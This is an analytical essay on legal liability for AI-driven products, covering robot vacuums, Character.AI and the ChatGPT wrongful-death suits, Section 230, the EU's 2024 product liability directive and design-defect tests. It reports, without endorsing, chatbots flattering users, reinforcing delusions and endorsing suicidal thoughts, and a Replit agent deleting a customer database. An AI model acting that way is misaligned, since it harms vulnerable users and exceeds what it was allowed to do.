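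Metz reports that iRobot collected examples for the camera system by first buying all the realistic joke-shop feces it could find online. Staff then made hundreds of models from Play-Doh, painted them brown and photographed them from different angles and in different light. Angle thought that every employee with a pet had also photographed real feces. In Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*, Angle puts the number of Play-Doh models at "many, many thousands". Whether the examples resembled what robots would meet in customers' homes matters more than the exact number, and it can't be established by counting models.

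When the j7+ detects an obstacle, it can send a photo to the owner's phone. The owner can then tell it to keep away from the object or clean around it, now and in future. This adds human judgement, but only for obstacles the robot detects.

#### What the promise covers

iRobot also introduced a Pet Owner Official Promise, whose initials were no accident. If a j7+ fails to avoid pet waste in its first year, the company replaces the robot. The small print in iRobot's *Introducing our promise to you & your pets* limits this to solid waste from cats and dogs.

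iRobot's terms in Australia and New Zealand now cover ten models, with six months' protection for refurbished ones. Owners must have set up the robot in iRobot's app, and must report the accident within seven days and have pictures of the soiled robot ready. The terms exclude hairballs, vomit and anything "non-formed", as well as damage to carpets and floors and the cost of cleaning them.

Under these terms, Jesse Newton would have received a new robot, much as he did from the shop, and nothing for the rug or his three hours of cleaning. The promise covers only the robot, which in many such accidents is the part that costs iRobot the least to put right. It doesn't replace an owner's other rights. Under iRobot's British and European terms, buyers keep their statutory rights if the product is defective.

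iRobot could also use claims made under the promise to estimate how often the repair fails, since it knows roughly how many robots it has sold. The estimate would be too low, because an owner whose sick dog caused the mess has no reason to file a claim.

#### Independent tests

Reviewers have generally found that the detector works. Reviewed's *These two robot vacs claim to avoid dog poop* describes an early test with imitation mess made from brownie mix, chunky peanut butter, powdered sugar and milk. The testers laid it out as a maze on a conference table and ran the robots several times from different starting points. The j7+ touched none of it, while a Samsung robot nudged one pile and backed away. Tom's Guide's *iRobot Roomba j7+ review* also found that the robot avoided fake dog mess, though it did not recognise a medium-sized dog toy as an obstacle.

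A home test shows how one robot behaved once, in one room, according to Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested*. The review site RTINGS uses a more demanding method, which Lanctot explains in *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*. Testers put shoes, socks, cables, a pet bowl and two deposits of fake waste in fixed places, half of them on or near carpet. They record three runs and score the worst. Any contact with the waste counts as a failure.

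When RTINGS retested the j7+ in July 2025, the robot avoided 93 percent of obstacles on bare floor and 58 percent on carpet, according to the site's updated *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021). It always avoided the pet waste.

The robot avoided both deposits in all three runs. This is good evidence that iRobot improved it, since a Roomba without the camera would have driven through them. But six encounters are too few to provide more than weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a robot that failed 39 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all six. If a million owners each had one such accident in the robot's path every year, the test result would be compatible with anything from no soiled floors to about 390,000 a year.

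None of these tests used soft feces, which are the harder part of the problem. An upset stomach is one of the likelier reasons for a trained dog to defecate indoors, and soft feces spread furthest on wheels and brushes. Reviewed considered a more liquid recipe but dropped it because it might have caused an electrical short. The promise also excludes soft feces.

#### Robots without the repair

iRobot did not add the repair to every model. RTINGS also tested the Roomba 105, a newer robot that has no object recognition. The *iRobot Roomba 105 Robot Vacuum Review* gives it an avoidance rate of zero on both surfaces and records that it did not always avoid pet waste. iRobot had a working detector about five years after Newton's accident but kept selling robots without one, which presumably lets customers without pets pay less. Whether a claimant could use the j7+ as evidence against an older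 or simpler Roomba is a separate question.

Other makers' robots vary as well. In mid-2025, Vacuum Wars, another review site, reported that most vacuums failed at least one of its five obstacle tests, which included imitation solid waste. The site's *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* describes a newer course of 24 household objects and a more chaotic "torture test". Buyers should look past the overall scores, because a robot that touches pet waste could still rank well if it is excellent with cables and socks. In RTINGS' formula for obstacle avoidance, always avoiding pet waste earns a bonus worth 4 percent, though touching it also lowers other parts of the score.

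### Repairs that caused new problems

The j7+ stays so far from obstacles that it leaves some of the floor around them dirty. This makes sense for dog mess but less sense for a sock. Lanctot notes that a robot able to recognise objects can keep well clear of waste and pass closer to shoes.

Other repairs have had worse results. Google's fix for unbalanced training pictures led Gemini to produce inaccurate historical scenes. Uber added a one-second braking delay to deal with false alarms, but in Tempe the system delayed braking for a real hazard.

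iRobot's repair harmed some of the people who helped to make it. A camera that must recognise objects in real homes needs pictures of real homes, so the company collected them from employees and paid volunteers. In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela who were labelling such pictures shared at least 15 of them in social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet and others showed a child, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). The pictures came from development versions of the j7 series, PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022) reported.

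Angle replied that collecting such data was necessary to train the robots, and that the pictures came from people who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. Both points have some force, but while the general test agreement mentioned machine learning and object detection, the versions that MIT Technology Review saw never stated explicitly that other people would look at the pictures. Nearly a dozen participants told the magazine they felt misled. One of them, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly but still objected that a contractor had been able to export the images.

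iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI, the company that had hired the labellers. The leak was not an unavoidable price of detecting dog mess, since tighter control over who could copy the pictures would have reduced the risk. But no test of the vacuum could have revealed it. The robot photographed the rooms as its makers intended, and the harm happened on other people's computers, thousands of miles from the floor it was cleaning.

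## Is an AI system a product in law, and who can be sued?

Strict liability applies only to products, so somebody harmed by anything else usually has to prove negligence. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that many judges follow, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. A robot vacuum such as a Roomba clearly fits that definition, and a fault in its rules counts as a fault in the machine because the rules are stored inside it.

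An app or a chatbot is harder to classify than a physical good because the customer receives no object. Under the Restatement, other things can count as products if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of physical goods. Judges have therefore had to decide whether software qualifies.

### Why courts hesitated over software

In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten the wrong ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It ruled that the information in the book was not a product, and it feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing what they knew. But it accepted that aeronautical charts were products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass, and it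 remarked that software that fails to work as designed might be one too.

In 2022, Raji and colleagues noted that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. They expected such claims to face fewer difficulties when the software was inside a physical machine than when it stood alone. They also noted that most harm from software had been financial, such as lost work after a crash, and that courts generally left such losses to contract law. The absence of verdicts therefore did not mean that judges had ruled dangerous apps exempt.

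### Snapchat's speed display

In May 2017, three young men aged 17 to 20 died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat, whose Speed Filter let users add their current speed to a photo or video. The parents of two of them sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design.

Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them. According to the parents, many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn a reward. They alleged that Snap knew or should have known this from news articles, a petition, an earlier lawsuit and at least three accidents, and that its warnings against using the filter while driving had not worked.

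Snap relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by others. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Wardlaw (2021) rejected this defence for the Ninth Circuit because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of the filter and the reward system, and Snap could have made both safer without altering anything its users posted. Wardlaw added that the parents could not have held Snap liable for showing the men other users' pictures of speeding, because that claim would have treated Snap as a publisher.

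The court did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash. Snap removed the filter the following month. Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, thought Section 230 would probably still apply whenever an alleged design defect produces other people's content, which would cover most lawsuits against online services. Even on that reading, the ruling matters for specification failures, because the maker chooses what a product rewards.

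### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Snap's case was about negligence, so the court did not need to rule on strict liability for apps. The leading decision on strict liability for a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character.AI is an app that lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and other roles. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after using it for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

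The company argued that its app was a service. Conway found other courts divided. A Florida judge had treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed the app had distracted the driver. A California judge had found Facebook more like a service, but had not considered whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

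| About the app's design | About what the chatbots expressed |
|---|---|
| It did not confirm users' ages | Some conversations were sexual |
| It had no way to report problems | Some characters made remarks about suicide |
| It gave characters human mannerisms | |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | |

Conway reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed the boy, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The line is therefore less clear than the table suggests. Training a chatbot to please its users is a design decision, but a claimant can usually show its effects only by quoting what the chatbot wrote. A claim about the training objective would probably be stronger than one about a single bad reply, since the company chose the objective before any conversation.

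Lawyers have read the ruling differently. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, called its article *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, agree that courts have not definitively classed AI as a product, but they warn companies that juries may treat it as one. Conway decided the question for Garcia's design claims, but she ruled before trial, when a judge must assume that the claimant's allegations are true, and other courts do not have to follow her. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

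#### Suing the companies behind the maker

Conway allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm, although Google had not released Character.AI. Character Technologies' founders had worked on a chatbot model at Google, which had declined to release it, citing its safety policies. Garcia alleged that Google knew from its own research that such a model was dangerous, and then supplied the specialised computing power the app needed to run. Conway distinguished this from a service that anyone can use, such as an ordinary Twitter account. A company that only rents out standard servers would therefore be much harder to sue.

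The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on whether they had controlled the company so completely that the court could disregard its legal separation from them.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

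OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His earlier thoughts are relevant to causation, although a product can make an existing danger worse. The referrals support OpenAI's claim that it had safeguards, but they also suggest the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and let the conversations continue.

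OpenAI also blamed misuse, citing terms that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). Those terms give the maker of a general-purpose chatbot weak protection, because people in distress were bound to confide in it and few would have read the terms first.

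#### How the litigation has grown

Seven more product liability suits followed in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, so one judge handles their common questions before trial. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a breakdown of eight of them from the motion for coordination. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, so the dispute is about protecting adults as well as children.

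The coordinated cases arose from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made this model flatter users. The withdrawal gives the claimants evidence of a general problem that OpenAI acknowledged, but it does not prove that flattery caused any of these deaths.

By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. In April, a judge declined to pause it while the state cases went ahead (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

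On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. A charge of misleading the public does not require proof that ChatGPT is a product, so the states avoid much of the argument in the families' cases.

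Four more private claimants sued the same day. One case was on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had died. At the start of December, the families were still trying to establish whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the state's power to restrict speech, including by making people pay damages for it. Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, even where a child had died. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* says "a mountain of case-law precedent" supports this argument. The company also relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

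Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. It had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing that they communicate ideas in the same way. Conway also drew on an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI system.

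*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses the words "at this stage", which left the company free to raise the point again. The critics argue persuasively that users have an interest in what a chatbot tells them, whoever or whatever composed it. But protecting the output would not necessarily defeat every design claim. For example, requiring an app to check users' ages does not restrict which ideas it may express to adults.

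The question will probably come up again. Miller (2026) suggests in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that lawsuits by the victims' families could give courts a chance to settle it.

### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230 covers information from "another information content provider", so a social network can use it as a defence when somebody sues over another user's post. A chatbot's maker is in a weaker position, because its own model composes the replies. According to a Daily Journal report on Garcia's case, the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. OpenAI has nevertheless raised it in Raine's case.

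Some products fall between these two positions. Alexa read a ten-year-old a dare from somebody else's web page, but Amazon's software had selected it as an answer to the child. A claimant would do better to base the claim on that selection than on the page's content.

Lawyers have already used this approach against social media companies. In March 2026, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm from a young woman's addiction to their platforms. Her lawyers focused on features designed to keep young people using the platforms, rather than on particular posts, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

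A company may also owe no duty to the person harmed. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Conway found a duty in Garcia's case because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. That reasoning is easier to apply to an app's users than to strangers whom a user attacks.

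### When the only loss is money

Courts in the US and elsewhere generally do not allow people to recover a purely financial loss through product liability, because they expect customers to protect themselves by contract. If a vacuum ruins a rug, the owner has lost property and can sue, but if an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, the company may have lost only time and revenue. It is much less certain that deleted data count as property. Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent deleted, would have had to overcome the objection that his loss was purely financial if Replit had not recovered the data. A customer could sue under the contract instead, but software companies usually write terms that limit what they owe.

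A claimant can avoid the rule by suing for misrepresentation. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page on the site made clear, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, to a customer who had reasonably relied on incorrect information from its chatbot. The airline owed the customer a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot was a product or why it had made the mistake. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its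 own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

A claim like Moffatt's is simple when a company gives a customer a false answer about its own prices. It is less useful when a product behaves badly without stating anything false. The Newtons' Roomba made no statement to them, and a chatbot can flatter someone into a bad decision without getting any facts wrong.

### The new European rules

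The European Union has settled by statute much of what US courts are deciding case by case. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that the EU has had strict liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a major update can count as placing a product on the market again, so a chatbot launched in 2025 could later come under the new rules.

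The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It also covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product.

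Information is still not a product under EU law. The EU's highest court held this in *Krone* (2021), a case about a newspaper health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. European judges will therefore face a problem similar to Conway's, because the chatbot is a product but a company may argue that the chatbot's bad advice is only information. This argument seems weaker for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because the software's function is to produce the advice.

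#### Who is liable in Europe

A claimant can sue the manufacturer, which for software includes the developer and any company that sells the software under its own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer agreed to its inclusion. Such a component maker could be a company whose language model runs inside another company's app. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

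If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and if there is neither, to the company that stores and ships the product. A shop that cannot name any of these within a month of being asked becomes liable. An online marketplace can also be liable if it gives an average consumer the impression that it is the seller. When several companies are liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them, which helps considerably if the claimant does not know whether the model, the app or the device was at fault.

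#### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim, not companies. The old rules covered property damage only above a threshold of €500, which would have excluded many ruined rugs. The new directive has no threshold. It also covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, and data that a product has destroyed or corrupted, unless the data was used for work. The following table shows how the directive would treat losses like those in earlier cases if a defective product had caused them.

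| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A family's rug, ruined by a robot vacuum | Yes |
| The vacuum itself | No, the defective product is excluded |
| Family photos deleted by an AI agent | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| A business's customer database | No, it is professional data |
| An inbox used for both work and private life | No, even partly professional data are excluded |
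| Depression that a doctor has diagnosed | Yes |
| Ordinary distress after an upsetting conversation | No |
| A fare refund lost because of a chatbot's mistake | No, it is a purely financial loss |
| Discrimination by an algorithm | Not by itself |

The directive also makes some cases easier to prove, but claimants must still show a defect. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped people bring negligence claims over AI.

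A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges there would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they could not rewrite that law.

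### Can a company blame the machine?

California has ruled out an argument like Air Canada's. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, neither Replit nor a business using its agent could defeat a claim by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

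The statute does not classify AI systems as products or make companies automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else's negligence. OpenAI's main arguments in Raine's case therefore do not depend on the defence California removed.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. Claimants would then not need to establish, as Garcia had to, that an AI system is a product. In September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They were concerned mainly with cyberattacks by AI agents,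 so their proposal would probably do little for consumers with property damage such as a ruined carpet.

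## When is a specification failure a design defect?

Even after a court accepts that something is a product, the claimant has to prove a defect. US law recognises three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in how a particular unit was made, a design defect is a flaw in the plan for every unit, and a warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger. Newton's complaint would have been mainly about design, because every Roomba of that model followed the same rules.

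Design defects are harder to prove than manufacturing defects. Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised", so even a careful maker is liable. For a design defect, the claimant normally has to show that the maker could reasonably have done better. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) concludes that design cases are mostly about reasonableness and do not generally impose strict liability. The newsletter Hyperdimensional traces this to the current Restatement, published in 1998, which made design defect law more like negligence.

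### The American tests

US courts use two main tests for a design defect. Some apply only one, and others consider both.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. Florida's version covers any use that is intended or reasonably foreseeable, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The test is harder to apply to an AI system than to a phone that catches fire, because people know that AI systems make mistakes but have little idea how many to expect. The information that makers provide can also change what people expect.

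Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could feasibly have sold. This design must have been able to reduce a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out must have made the product "not reasonably safe". The jury also considers how useful the product is. According to Herbosch, the alternative could be a system with different training data, one that is easier for people to supervise, or a product with no AI at all. An ordinary vacuum cleaner would have prevented the damage to the Newtons' rug, because the person pushing it would have seen the mess. But it can't clean while its owners are asleep, so a court would probably not accept it as an alternative to a robot.

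This test resembles a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence. Under his formula, a company should take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

### The European test

The EU's 2024 directive treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The 1985 rules, which would cover a robot sold in 2016, use much the same test. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, so one buyer's hopes are not decisive.

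The court must consider how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. The new directive adds the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after the sale, which would have been relevant to a chatbot like Tay.

Claimants in Europe do not have to propose an alternative design, although evidence of one would help show what people could expect. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because somebody later sells a better one.

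### What a detector would have to cost

To illustrate the risk-utility test with invented figures, suppose one million robot vacuums each run once a day, and one run in 100,000 spreads a mess. That makes 365 million runs and 3,650 accidents a year. If each accident costs the household $1,000 and the robots last five years, the total loss is 3,650 × 5 × $1,000 = $18.25 million, or $18.25 per robot.

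| Cost of detection per robot | Total cost | Loss it would prevent | Worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 million | $18.25 million | Yes |
| $25 | $25 million | $18.25 million | No |

The table assumes that the detector never fails. The $15 version would have to prevent at least 82 percent of the accidents to be worth its cost. The answer also depends on the accident rate. If only one run in 200,000 spread a mess, the loss would halve and even the cheaper detector would cost too much. The two sides in a lawsuit would therefore argue about the accident rate, which outsiders can barely estimate because they lack the maker's complaint records.

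An average over all buyers can also be misleading. Suppose all the accidents happen in 400,000 homes with pets. Adding the $25 detector to those robots alone would cost $10 million and still prevent the whole $18.25 million loss. This supports selling one model with a detector and a cheaper one without, as iRobot now does, but that approach works only if pet owners know which model they are buying.

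#### Was detection feasible in 2016?

A claimant has to show that the alternative design was feasible at the time. A Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The Roomba j7+, which iRobot released in 2021, therefore isn't enough by itself to prove that a robot sold in 2016 was defective.

The evidence about 2016 favours iRobot. Even its camera-equipped models, which cost at least $300 more than Newton's robot, could not recognise objects. The price difference covered more than a camera, but even a tenth of it is at least $30 per robot, well above the $18.25 limit in the example. Recognising objects by camera was therefore probably not a reasonable alternative for a cheap robot.

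A simpler sensor might have been feasible. A claimant would have a much better case if iRobot's records showed that one of the pressure or smell sensors it was considering around then had worked at a low cost. iRobot would also find it harder to argue that a detector wasn't feasible for a Roomba sold without one after 2021, which leaves the argument about cost.

### Did the Roomba work as advertised?

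The Ringer, commenting on Newton's post in 2016, found "no design failure on iRobot's part" and wrote that the vacuum had "worked as advertised". It ridiculed the idea that iRobot should add a dog mess detector, and asked whether the company should then also add detectors for cat vomit and spilled chili.

iRobot can show that the robot worked as advertised, which is a good defense against a claim that it lied about the robot or built that unit badly. The defense is weak against a design claim, because a product with a design defect does what its maker designed it to do. The advertising can even help the claimant. iRobot sold a machine that cleaned on a schedule without supervision, so buyers could reasonably expect to leave it alone.

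Pets are also part of the ordinary use of a household vacuum. iRobot's manual included instructions for keeping the robot away from pet bowls. An owner whose puppy fouls a rug is not misusing the robot. People forget to let a dog out often enough that a maker can expect it, though in many states a jury could reduce the Newtons' damages because they forgot.

The Ringer makes a better point with its chili example, which is that no maker can design for everything that might land on a floor. U.S. Chamber of Commerce lawyers make the same argument about cars, citing Florida cases in which courts refused to make manufacturers the insurers of every foreseeable accident. The risk-utility test deals with this by considering the frequency and cost of each hazard. Chili on the floor at 1.30 a.m. is presumably rarer than dog mess, and one camera might detect both.

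The Newtons would have had a reasonable case under the consumer expectations test. They had no idea that a Roomba could spread dog mess through a house, and a jury might well agree that a vacuum should not make a house much dirtier. iRobot would reply that everybody knows anything that rolls through dog mess will spread it. A European court would face much the same disagreement. Under the risk-utility test, a claim based on the missing detector would probably have failed in 2016, so the Newtons' chances would have depended on which test their state used.

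### When is a warning enough?

A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. A warning was feasible in 2016. iRobot's spokesman gave the necessary advice to a newspaper in a sentence or two, and the company could have printed it beside the scheduling instructions.

Makers do not have to warn people about obvious dangers. The Chamber cites a Florida case in which a court found no duty to warn that releasing the emergency brake of a running car in gear was dangerous. iRobot could argue that the risk from dog mess was just as obvious. But the schedule caused the trouble, and the risk is less obvious to somebody setting a schedule weeks in advance than to somebody watching the robot approach the mess. The Newtons would also have had to show that they would have read the warning and acted on it, for instance by running the robot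 in the daytime.

According to the Restatement's commentary, a warning is not a substitute for a reasonably safe design. If a maker can reasonably remove a danger, it should do so rather than rely on a warning that would leave much of the danger in place. Under the preamble to the EU directive, warnings similarly cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Herbosch suggests that the developer of an unsafe AI agent may avoid product liability by warning users adequately, but this is too generous to makers as a general rule.

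The invented figures show why makers may still prefer warnings. Suppose a line in the manual prevents one accident in five. The remaining loss is $14.6 million, less than the $15 million cost of the cheaper detector. An almost free warning has made the detector look like a bad investment, although four-fifths of the accidents still happen. The calculation also leaves out that owners lose much of what they paid for if they have to stop scheduling the robot.

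A warning is most likely to be enough when the maker cannot remove the danger at a reasonable cost and users can easily avoid it without giving up the product's main function. "Do not pick up this robot by its brushes" would probably be enough. A warning is much weaker protection for people who never see it, such as a pedestrian or another driver. The maker usually has to warn only the user or whoever supervises the product, so everyone else's safety depends on that person paying attention.

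People will also read only so many warnings. The Chamber argues against requiring more of them, since consumers may come to ignore them all. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to build safety into the design.

### Which claim fits which cause?

| What went wrong | Example | Likely claim | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | A feed tuned to comments and reshares | Design defect | A different objective was feasible and kept the product useful |
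| A case nobody covered | Crash alerts set off by skiing | Design or warning defect | The maker could reasonably have anticipated and tested for it |
| Bad data | Brown socks labelled as dog mess | Design defect or, on Herbosch's argument, manufacturing defect | Better data were feasible, or the data departed from the maker's plan |

When a product is designed to pursue the wrong objective, the alternative design is one with a different objective. This change can be cheap because it may require only new software. Obermeyer and colleagues' repair of the hospital cost algorithm is the kind of evidence a claimant needs, because the repair required no new kind of data.

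The drawbacks of a safer objective are harder to assess when it reduces the time people spend on a product. A company will count that as a loss, but a court should be more interested in whether users lose anything they value, since utility in the risk-utility test means usefulness to users. The company's loss and the users' loss are sometimes hard to separate, because people who spend less time on an app may be enjoying it less.

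When a specification doesn't cover a case, the argument is usually about testing. Herbosch points out that a person injured by a self-driving car may have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that kind of crash. Some scholars think extra tests cost little compared with the harm they prevent. Others reply that nobody can test every scenario or predict which ones matter. Each side is right about some products. Apple could have tested its crash alerts on a ski slope for very little money, but nobody might ever think to test an unusual sequence of movements by several vehicles.

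#### Is bad training data a manufacturing defect?

Herbosch argues that courts should sometimes treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. The argument depends on how broadly the product is defined. If the product includes the learning algorithm, the training process and the resulting model, a mistake in training is part of the design. If the product is only the finished set of numbers and operations that turns an input into an output, training is how the company manufactures it, and bad data would resemble bad steel used to make a physical product.

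The classification matters because a company is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. A claimant alleging such a defect would not need to propose a better design or show that the company should have noticed the problem.

The argument works well for some bad data. Suppose a company's written instructions tell workers to label only real or imitation dog mess, and a worker mistakenly labels thousands of brown socks as dog mess. Both the data and the resulting robot depart from the company's plan. This is true even though every robot has the same fault, just as a factory could put the same bad steel into every car.

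It works less well when the company gets the data it planned to get. If the company decides to photograph dog mess only on pale floors, the robot's failure on dark carpets follows from the plan. The accurate but misleading pneumonia records are a similar case. These are design problems even if training counts as manufacturing, because the company chose the wrong material.

There is also the practical objection that a claimant can show a departure from a plan only if the company had one. A company that wrote down exactly what its data should contain would give claimants a standard to use against it, while one that collected whatever it could find might argue that it got what it intended. Courts could reduce this problem by inferring a minimum standard, for example that a maker intends its labels to be correct.

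Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way, and that the distinction between manufacturing and design seems "somewhat forced" for AI. The case for the reclassification is largely economic. If developers do not pay for their reasonable errors, the victims or the businesses using the system do. As a less drastic option, Herbosch suggests that courts apply the test of a reasonable alternative design more strictly and consider whether the maker should have used AI at all. This approach would also cover a system that learned the wrong objective from perfect data.

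### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car ran a stop sign, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour (Insurance Journal (2026)), and hit an SUV parked off the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

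Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They claimed that the car should have had a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

On 1 August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla about a third of that, $42.57 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

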